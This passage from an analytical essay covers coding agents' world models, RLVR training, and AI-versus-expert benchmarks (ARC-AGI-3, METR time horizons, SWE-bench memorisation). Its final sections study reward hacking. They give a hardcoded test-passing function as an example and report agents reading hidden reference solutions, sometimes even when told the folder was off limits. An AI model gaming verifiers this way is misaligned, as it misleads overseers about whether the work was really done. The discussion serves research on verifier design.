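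Many programs can fit a short record, so WorldCoder looks for one in which some sequence of actions would earn a reward. For example, an agent told to open a door with a key might assume that touching the key earns a reward. It then goes to the key and learns something even if the assumption was wrong. The guess about the green square is optimistic in the same way.

WorldCoder also has to decide which draft to revise. If a draft explains a share h of the recorded moves, WorldCoder models the chance that revising it will produce a perfect program as Beta(1 + 5h, 1 + 5(1 − h)). It draws a random number from each draft's distribution and revises the draft with the highest number. Each failed revision adds 1 to the second parameter of that draft's distribution. A draft that explains 60% of the moves starts with a mean of 0.57, compared with 0.50 for one that explains half. After three failures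 its mean falls to 0.40, so WorldCoder usually revises the other draft next.

WorldCoder tests its agent on simple grid games, including Sokoban. The agent needed far less experience than a conventional deep reinforcement-learning system, which took over a million steps to learn Sokoban with two boxes. GPT-4's pretraining data surely included text about Sokoban, which gave the agent a large head start. But an agent that had the same knowledge and reasoned about each move, without writing a program, could not play effectively.

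Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, searched for the program with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from Go programs. Each branch of the tree is a different way of writing the simulator. At each step, the language model continues a partial program in a new way, improves a whole program after seeing a move it got wrong, or fixes a crash. The search spends most of its effort on branches whose programs predict more of the recorded moves, but it still tries neglected ones. (The researchers call these programs code world models, but they have little in common with Meta's CWM, which predicts execution from its weights.)

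The method was tested on 18 environments. For each one, the model received a written description and usually ten recorded runs. GPT-4 Turbo's programs scored 91% at predicting recorded moves in environments where the agent chose from a fixed list of actions, but only 40% where actions were continuous, as in simulated robotics.

Small errors in a simulator can ruin a plan. In a simplified game about fighting monsters, a planner using a perfect program did as well as one using the real game. With a program that was 71% accurate, the planner closed only 31% of the gap between random play and planning with the real game. With one that was 64% accurate, it did slightly worse than random play. Dainese and colleagues attribute much of this to errors in predicting how the game ends, since endings are rare in recorded play. A program can predict the result of nearly every ordinary move and still fail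 to detect a win, so the planner has no goal to plan toward.

### Four ways to keep track of a game

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark launched in March 2026, is a set of games whose rules and goals the agent must work out by playing. The agent sees a 64×64 grid of colours and a list of allowed actions. The score compares the number of actions it takes on each completed level with a human baseline, and 100% means finishing every level in no more actions than the baseline. Foresight should therefore matter more than it does in most coding tasks.

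Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested how much a written simulator helps. All four versions of his agent could use files, a shell and Python:

- The first kept text notes about the game's rules.
- The second also had to maintain a simulator and a planner, in any form it liked.
- The third did the same, and received regular prompts to simplify its simulator by replacing special cases with shared rules.
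- The fourth had to write its simulator to a fixed interface, and it received programs that replayed every recorded attempt and reported any square that the simulator got wrong. It received the simplification prompts too.

Each version played 25 public games once with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at two levels of reasoning effort. Rodionov later ran the first and last versions, with some updates, on GPT-5.6 Sol.

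| Model and effort | Text notes | Free-form simulator | With simplification | With replay checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3% | – | – | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0% | – | – | 98.8% |

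The version with replay checks came first in all four main comparisons. If the four versions were equally good, one chosen in advance would do that only about once in 256 tries. But some of the margins are tiny. On one game with GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, the version with replay checks got stuck and scored 4.8%, while the version with text notes scored 90.6%. That game alone shifted the average by more than three points, which is more than the gap between first and second place in two of the four comparisons.

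Requiring a simulator without the checks helped only once, with GPT-5.4 at extra high effort. The GPT-5.5 agent did better with text notes, perhaps because maintaining the simulator took effort away from the game. Simplification helped in three of four cases and hurt the weakest agent, which may have been simplifying a model it didn't yet understand.

Model and reasoning effort mattered far more than the choice among the four versions, accounting for about 92% of the variance in the 16 main scores, compared with about 5% for the version. The replay checks were also expensive. GPT-5.5 with the checks at high effort used three times as many tokens, weighted by price, as GPT-5.5 with text notes at extra high effort, but scored lower (65.6% versus 72.5%).

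Strong agents may still need a world model, because the notes described the rules of each game, which also lets an agent predict what its actions will do. The agent with notes could also write short throwaway scripts. The study shows that capable agents gain little from having to keep their world model as a permanent program, unless they also have to check it. Even then, Rodionov can't attribute the gain to the replay alone, because the fixed interface and the templates were introduced with it.

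### Scores against the human baseline

The model's dominance in Rodionov's study depends on all the agents having a good memory. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 183 public levels using text notes, and took 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports that it had scored only 13.33% on the public games in the benchmark's official test. The official set-up discarded the model's reasoning after each move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning, and compressing it when it grew too long, tripled the score. Rodionov's agents also kept a continuous conversation throughout each game.

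Zeng, Wang and colleagues' system, Schema, makes the model write each game as a program and plan inside it. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it scored 95.35% on the public games. This was about the same as Rodionov's agent with text notes, even though Schema replayed the games that went badly and kept the better score.

The public games were online before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so they may have been in those models' training data. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tests models on games it has not published. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on these games. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

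The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public. For each level, it is the median number of actions taken by those who completed the level. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra beat the baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. The baseline excludes people who gave up on a level, so the model's lead over everyone who tried would presumably be larger.

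Astra's score depended heavily on memory. Its best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, but it scored 99.9% when it also kept its earlier reasoning. The notes recorded object positions, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand that Astra made up for each game. ARC Prize calls them "compact symbolic world models", but they were evidently incomplete, since Astra did so much better when it also had its earlier reasoning.

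Astra reached 99.9% without being able to run its own code, so it apparently did not need an executable simulator. In a separate test where it could run code, it still built one. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program that simulated navigation, then added combat and moving patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against what it observed.

### Training a small model to write simulators

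Astra and the GPT-5 models may owe some of this skill to RLVR, but successive models differ in too many ways for their scores to show how much. Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trained the skill directly in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*. They gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, the rules of a game in English and an example of play, and it had to write a working simulator in one attempt. They trained it on 23 games, first with SFT on correct programs and then with GRPO, and tested it on seven others.

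The reward combined four checks, and a program had to do well enough on the basic ones before the others counted. The table gives each check's weight in the reward and the average score over 25 programs per test game.

| Check | Weight | Before training | After SFT and GRPO | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program compiles and has the required functions | 0.15 | 77.5% | 86.3% | 98.4% |
| It behaves consistently in random play | 0.25 | 70.2% | 75.1% | 84.6% |
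| It follows the rules in about five example games | 0.30 | 8.5% | 14.4% | 33.8% |
| It handles hidden information, such as cards | 0.30 | 3.3% | 5.3% | 14.0% |

The overall score rose from 47.3% to 53.2%, compared with 66.7% for GPT-4o without special training. Most of the trained model's programs ran without trouble but simulated the wrong game. The score for following the rules rose to 14.4% only when SFT and GRPO were combined. It was 9.4% with SFT alone and 8.4% with GRPO alone.

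Nearly 90% of that improvement came from two of the seven games, a variant of chess and a board game called Y. On the other five, the average gain was less than one point. The reported error margins count each program as a separate sample, so they give little indication of how the model would do on another game.

The hardest function had to reconstruct a possible history of the game from what one player had seen. The model often left it as a stub that returned an empty list, so the researchers added a penalty for stubs. After training, some programs instead returned only the last action, with a comment that the full logic was too difficult.

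Nobody tried to use these simulators to play, and Dainese and colleagues' results suggest that most of them would be of little use to a planner. The task was also easier than ARC-AGI-3 in one respect, because the model read the rules instead of discovering them. The study is weak evidence that RLVR can improve simulator writing in a small model, and it doesn't test whether RLVR teaches a model to find out how an unfamiliar environment works.

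### Predictions that repeat the author's mistakes

An agent that misunderstands its environment can write the same misunderstanding into its simulator and its checks. *Predictive Code Worlds* (Wang, Mai and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to catch such mistakes in agents that write programs for robots. In one task, the robot had to open a drawer and put a bowl in it. The agent's first check counted the drawer as open if it was more than 5 centimetres out. When the researchers deliberately pushed the drawer back during development, it stopped at about 5.5 centimetres, and the check wrongly passed. The agent then raised the threshold to 10 centimetres.

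The researchers let a check influence the robot only after it had proved reliable in such trials. Ordinary practice gave them enough evidence to trust the failure warnings of only one of the 42 checks, because the robot rarely failed at the right moment. Introducing faults deliberately raised the number to 13. Replaying past moves in a game has the same limitation, because it can't expose an error about something that never happened.

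These agents also provide unusually direct evidence that prediction causes success. When the researchers secretly undid a step the robot had finished, the programs completed 29% of tasks with their predictions switched on and 14% with them switched off. However, the predictions helped the robot notice that something had gone wrong and did not help it choose between actions in advance.

Having the agent describe the task's world before writing the control program helped even more, raising the success rate of Qwen3.8-Flash, a small open model, from 49.4% to 78.2% on 80 tasks. The description included both measured facts, such as how far a drawer was open, and the expected effects of the agent's actions. The gain could therefore come from a better state representation, a transition model or both.

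### Whose world model it is

An agent with a working simulator has a world model, but that model belongs to the language model and its files together. Without the files and the conversation, the language model would face the same game as a beginner, as it did at the start of every new game in Rodionov's study. Sutton's objection that the weights never change applies in full. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a top-ranked ARC-AGI-3 agent that learns during a game only through its context and its files, where it records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts.

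But an agent can keep the file. WorldCoder, for example, can take its program into a similar environment and edit it there. Programs like this are the self-built simulators that Javed asks for, and an agent that plans with one is doing the search that LeCun says a pure language model lacks.

The agent's lasting gain is the skill of working out how an environment behaves. This skill includes general expectations, such as that walls block movement, and the ability to notice a wrong prediction and fix the rule behind it. A model that gained this skill from RLVR would not have learned any particular environment, but it could learn many of them as needed. This differs from storing a transition model in the weights, and it may be more useful for an agent that keeps encountering new software.

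A written model also makes it easier to test whether the agent relies on it. In the grid game, a researcher could change one line so that blue squares no longer stop the piece, then see whether the agent's plan changes. The test is imperfect because the agent may remember the rule from its conversation and ignore the file, but it is much simpler than finding and editing the same rule in a network's activations.

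Games suit this approach because their rules are few and fixed. A coding agent would benefit most from simulating something it can't safely run, such as a payment service. Programmers already write stand-ins for such services, called mocks, so that their tests don't charge anyone's card. An agent could write a mock from the service's past responses and correct it whenever a real response differed from the mock's prediction. But if none of those responses had been slow, the mock would always respond immediately, and the agent's code could pass every test and then fail the first time the real service responded slowly.

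## How coding and reasoning models compare with human experts

The human baseline on ARC-AGI-3 came from members of the public playing unfamiliar games. Other comparisons involve specialists, and models trained on checkable tasks now match or beat them in contests, on some research mathematics and on many software tasks. None of these comparisons measures prediction directly. But experts often have to predict which action will work because testing each one would be slow or expensive. The kinds of work where models still fall short therefore give some indication of what their training has not taught them.

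### Programming and mathematics contests

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) closely resembles RLVR in that a judging system runs submitted programs on hidden tests. Teams of three students share one computer for five hours. *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 world final, while the best human team solved 11. OpenAI said its system also had five hours, solved 11 of the problems on the first submission, and needed nine submissions for the hardest. Two models wrote candidate programs, and one of them chose which to submit. Choosing well requires estimating which program will pass the hidden tests, although running the candidates on home-made tests could also provide an estimate.

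At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, AI systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored 100%, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores, so the results can't show whether the AI systems or the best contestants would do better on harder problems.

The contestants in both are exceptionally good students, not working engineers or mathematicians. The problems also suit models trained with verifiers, since each is short, self-contained and known to have a solution.

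### Research mathematics

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, uses problems written by mathematicians, with definite answers that a program can check. When its hardest level, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The score is the share of problems solved, so it doesn't show how a mathematician would do on the same problems in the same time.

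The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had no known answer to check against. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof found with Claude. The Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and a 76,000-line version followed within the week. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof was therefore the joint work of a mathematician and a model, and no mathematician had managed one in the previous 167 years.

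A model can also make up for a low success rate by trying far more problems than a person could. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A human expert with a 9% success rate would do better to choose problems more carefully, but a laboratory with enough computing power can attempt them all and keep the results that pass checking.

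### Software tasks measured in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares models with people by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks in research and software engineering and 12 models released since 2019. Skilled people attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. It usually runs each model six times per task and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

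p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is h, since p is one half when t = h.

In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours and their 80% horizon at about 1.5 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Fitting the curve p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β) to these two horizons gives β = 2/3, where p is the probability of success, t is the time a human expert needs for the task, and h is the 50% horizon. On this curve, such a model would succeed at 84% of one-hour tasks and 31% of forty-hour tasks.

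According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people who set the human completion times have about five years' relevant experience on average, but no more context for a task than the model has. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. A programmer who has maintained a project for years could finish many of the same tasks much faster, so a model that matches these people may still be far behind the maintainer.

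A model's chance of success also varies widely among tasks near its 50% horizon, so length alone evidently doesn't determine how hard a task is for a model. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

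METR had warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because its test suite had too few tasks that the latest models failed. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR updated the evaluation with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

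The rate of improvement is more certain than the horizon of any one model. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the interval was wide because METR had few very long tasks and had often estimated the human times for those instead of measuring them.

METR's method also excludes failed human attempts. If three people try a task, and one finishes in four hours while two give up after ten, the recorded length is four hours, which makes the task look easier than it was. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as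 the usual difference between one person and another, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

### Experts working with and without AI

Another way to compare models with experts is to measure how much the models help them. In 2025, METR studied 16 experienced open-source developers working on 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, but they took 19% longer when it was allowed. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them about 20% of their time.

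The trial used models from early 2025, which are now far out of date. Its most lasting lesson is that familiarity with a codebase matters. These developers had worked on their projects for years and already knew where things were and what a change was likely to break. A model had to work this out from the files, and the developers then had to check what it had done. The developers differed from METR's contractors largely in how well they knew one particular environment. A world model of a repository would have to supply that knowledge.

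METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools but reported a selection problem in a February 2026 update. Many developers did not want to work without AI, and some withheld the tasks for which they most wanted it. Results from the remaining tasks therefore probably understated the benefit of AI.

A later pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoided this problem by giving every participant AI. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The newer model therefore helped more, but the pilot had no group without AI, so it could not measure how much either model helped compared with working unaided.

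### Research tasks inside OpenAI

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported the clearest figures on real research work, based on the company's measurements of its own agents. In October 2026, the agents independently completed an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI. Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, since the mix of tasks also changed.

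No person attempted the same tasks for comparison. According to an earlier OpenAI report from September, an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, tasks with uncertain outcomes were excluded, and the human times were estimates. The report also found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months needed at least one human intervention.

These results look much weaker than METR's. Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's two October figures, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two ranges, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. A working week is about 18 times as long as that 50% horizon. The curve was fitted to only two points, so its exact fit isn't evidence that it is the right curve, but the estimates give a sense of the gap.

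Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% reliability in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He finds that time horizon estimates based on METR's data are 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the horizon inside Google. He argues that benchmarks favor tidy tasks that can be scored mechanically, while real work is messy.

Part of this gap may come from counting impossible tasks as failures. METR chooses tasks that people can complete, but a researcher may delegate an idea that could never have worked or a request that nobody could interpret. If 30% of the delegated tasks at each length were like that, even a perfect agent would never reach an 80% success rate. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to attempt a random sample of the delegated tasks, with the same instructions and no chance to ask questions.

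Models also fall short of people in other tests on real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff, and none met its standard for an employee. In one task in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR still saw progress in designing evaluations, rating newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

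METR saw a similar weakness when it tested Claude Mythos 5 in June. The model solved some difficult software tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, but on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise (METR, 2026). Its successor, Mythos 5.2, was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but METR (2026) still judged Mythos 5.2 unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

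### Whether models remember SWE-bench's repositories

SWE-bench Verified was long the standard test of whether a model could do a programmer's work. People had already fixed all 500 of its issues publicly, so a model could have seen the answers in training. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The leading models it tested could also reproduce some of the original fixes or other details from memory.

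In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much this familiarity helps. They gave models an issue's identifier and a little of its description, without the repository, then revealed the rest piece by piece. Human experts judged whether each model brought up details not yet in the prompt. Every model did so for more than 65% of the issues, and recalled parts of the actual fix or tests for more than 18%.

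The main experiment disguised the repositories in four ways without changing what the code does:

1. A language model rewrote the description of the issue, and a person checked that the meaning was the same.
2. A translation layer renamed the project's files, classes and functions. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The layer turned the agent's commands back into the original names before running them.
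3. The researchers reordered the functions and classes within the files that needed fixing.
4. They rewrote the code around the bug in a different form, with the same behaviour and the same bug.

For the last two, they ran the project's tests to confirm that the bug remained and nothing else had broken. Each agent then tried to fix the original and disguised versions.

| Model | Original, issues fixed | Disguised, issues fixed | Original, average actions | Disguised, average actions |
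|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 46 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11 | 20 |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 20 | 33 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 51 | 92 |

Gemini attempted only the 300 issues with the strongest evidence of leakage, which may be why its score fell the most. Renaming caused most of the drop, lowering the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points on its own. Rewriting the issue's description didn't change the scores of two of them and lowered DeepSeek's by two points.

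The agents also had to spend much more effort navigating the disguised code. On one Django issue, an agent searched for a familiar method name and went almost straight to the faulty file. In the disguised version, it listed directories, read tests and built a small reproduction of the bug. It submitted the same fix both times, but took 217 actions in the disguised version instead of 37.

Chen, Yang and colleagues used 110 issues created after GPT-5.4-mini's release to test whether unfamiliar names make any repository harder to work on, even one the model hasn't memorized. The model fixed 17.3% of the issues with or without the disguise and needed only 8% more actions with it, compared with 76% more on SWE-bench Verified. This supports their explanation, but 17.3% is only 19 issues. If the model had lost the same proportion of its successes as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have fixed four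 or five fewer, and chance could easily hide a difference that small.

Some of this familiarity is also arguably expertise rather than cheating. Recalling a fix is cheating, but knowing where Django keeps its database code is part of a Django programmer's expertise, and the disguise takes away both. Renaming everything would also slow down a programmer who had used Django for ten years. The experiment therefore shows that the agents rely heavily on knowledge of these particular projects, but not how much of that knowledge is memory of the answers. All four models still solved at least 74% as many issues in the disguised version as in the original, so memory of familiar names explains only part of their success.

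### How much reward training contributed

To credit RLVR with expert-level performance, one has to compare the same model before and after RLVR training. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) includes an early comparison of this kind. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a base model, without demonstrations, using rewards for correct answers and for following a format. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised its accuracy to 86.7%.

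The finished R1 model, which also learned from demonstrations, was rated higher than 96.3% of human participants on Codeforces, a programming contest site. But it fixed only 49.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base. DeepSeek said it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate. R1 improved most on the kinds of task where it had received the most reward training. This pattern is better evidence for RLVR's contribution than a single before-and-after score.

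A rise in single-attempt score from 15.6% to 71.0% could still come from making existing abilities more reliable, as Yue and colleagues argued. Published gains in open models are also smaller on the long tasks that matter to coding agents. Yao and colleagues' terminal agent, a small 2026 model, gained only about seven points from a short course of reward training with GRPO and remained far from expert level.

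Trends across the leading models give a rough idea of what more reward training did. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) says he had thought that greatly expanded reinforcement learning might give models an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached little more than two hours. The horizon's doubling time had fallen from about 210 days over the long run to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, and the latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Progress sped up steadily while companies expanded RLVR, without the sudden jump that some expected. Companies also enlarged their models and improved their data and tools over the same years, so this speedup can't all be attributed to RLVR either.

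Nobody outside the companies can separate these causes for the strongest systems, because their training is not public. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers told the company that its coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, so some of that model's ability may come from better pretraining. Even an evaluator with inside access can't publish everything it learns. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

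Models are strongest in mathematics and coding, where programs can check the results, and weaker at choosing research directions, where success is vague or slow to confirm. This is the pattern one would expect if RLVR had produced much of their skill. But OpenAI's figures for individual kinds of work fit this explanation less well. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for inference, which means running finished models for users. A program can test whether inference code is fast and gives correct results, so if RLVR explained the models' strengths, the agents should have done well at these tasks too.

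The difference may come from what each job requires the agent to predict. Checking on a training run mostly requires it to recognise the run's current state, so a good state representation is enough. Fast inference code has to use time and memory efficiently on particular hardware, and Bogomolov and Zharov found that models are poor at predicting how much of either a program will use, even for ordinary tests. A simpler explanation is that the inference tasks were longer or left less room for error.

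### What expert-level success implies about prediction

An expert programmer who changes a familiar system usually has some idea of what will happen. A model with the same success rate may have less foresight and compensate with speed, wide reading and many experiments. When proving a theorem in Lean, for example, a model can try a step and see the exact result instead of predicting it. Judging which lines of argument are worth pursuing is harder. It requires estimating how promising a position is, which a chess player can also do without calculating every reply. A system could be superhuman at this and still have only a modest transition model, meaning a limited ability to predict what its actions will do.

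Some evidence suggests that agents use foresight rather than trial and error. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions, and that they often write code in one go, while a person would write and test it repeatedly. An agent relying on trial and error would take more actions and test more often. To get a program right at the first attempt, an agent must either anticipate what the program will do or have seen enough similar programs to know what usually works.

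The disguised repositories help a little in choosing between these explanations. Renaming changes how everything looks but not what each edit does. If the agents had relied on familiar names to predict the effects of their edits, the disguise should have caused many more failed edits and repeated tests. Instead, more than 80% of the additional actions went into exploring the repository. DeepSeek-v4-Flash needed about 54 more actions per issue, and only about nine of those were edits or tests. The agents had mainly lost knowledge of the state, meaning where things were, and they could recover much of it by looking. Their knowledge of what edits do seems to have been less affected, though the agents that failed may have made wrong edits without testing them.

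Choosing a good experiment requires predicting the possible results and judging which would be worth having. Models that fall short of experts may be weak at either. Mythos 5's poor choice of measures looks more like a failure of judgement. A laboratory could test this by asking its agents and researchers to forecast the results of the same training runs before the runs begin. If the agents forecast as well as the researchers but still proposed worse experiments, they would lack research judgement rather than a world model.

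## What the rewards fail to check and how far skills transfer

RLVR cannot directly train research judgement, because no program can score a choice of experiment when an agent makes it. Even when a program can score the work, it usually checks only part of what people want. What a model learns therefore depends on what its verifier measures, and how useful that learning is for other tasks depends on how much of it transfers.

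### One reward for three different functions

Suppose the verifier for the page-count bug runs three tests. Ten items at three to a page should fill 4 pages, nine items at three to a page should fill 3, and one item at five to a page should fill 1. An agent could submit this function:

```
def page_count(items, per_page):
    if (items, per_page) == (10, 3):
        return 4
    if (items, per_page) == (9, 3):
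        return 3
    return 1
```

It does no arithmetic, but it passes all three tests. Another agent might make an honest mistake and write `round(items / per_page + 0.4)`, which also passes. The table compares both with a formula that always rounds up.

| Items and page size | Correct formula | Stored answers | Rounding mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 items, 3 to a page (tested) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
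| 9 items, 3 to a page (tested) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 item, 5 to a page (tested) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 items, 3 to a page | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 31 items, 30 to a page | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The verifier gives all three functions a reward of 1, so GRPO reinforces them equally. Storing the answers is reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what the task was meant to require. Almost any hidden test with new inputs would catch it. The rounding mistake is harder to catch because it gives a wrong answer only when the last page is less than a tenth full. No test of outputs can measure whether the next programmer will understand the code.

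### Passing patches that maintainers would reject

METR (2026) measured how much the tests miss in real projects. Four maintainers of the open-source Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for issues in SWE-bench Verified. Most of these patches had passed the tests. The maintainers reviewed them alongside 47 human patches that the projects had merged, without knowing who had written which. They would have merged only 68% of the human patches, so METR scored the agents relative to that figure. After this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

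Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code. An agent with better foresight might have avoided those mistakes. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Such code is harder for people to change later, but the verifier gives its reward long before then, so RLVR gives an agent no reason to anticipate the problem. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of mergeable patches barely rose, but many patches that would have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality.

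Each agent in METR's study had one attempt, whereas a human developer can revise a patch after a reviewer's comments, and better prompting might have fixed many of the problems. METR therefore does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. Tests can also reject valid solutions, as some in SWE-bench Verified did. OpenAI explains that programmers often write tests to check one particular change.

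A better reward can close some of these gaps. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained a coding agent with the reward

R = G × F,

where F is the fraction of the requested checks that pass, and G is 1 if all the existing tests still pass and 0 otherwise. An agent that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks earns 0.25. An agent that satisfies all 12 but breaks one of 100 existing tests earns nothing. This penalises broken code directly, as long as somebody has written a test for it, but it still does nothing for readability.

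### How often coding agents cheat

Opportunities to cheat are common. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that three leading models, when prompted to look for shortcuts, found ways to pass 22% of 1,860 terminal tasks without solving them.

Agents also take shortcuts without encouragement. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, left each task's reference solution and tests in a folder that the agent could open, and recorded whether the agent opened it. The table shows the share of tasks on which agents opened the folder under three sets of instructions.

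| Agent's model | No warning | General warning against unintended solutions | Folder explicitly off limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

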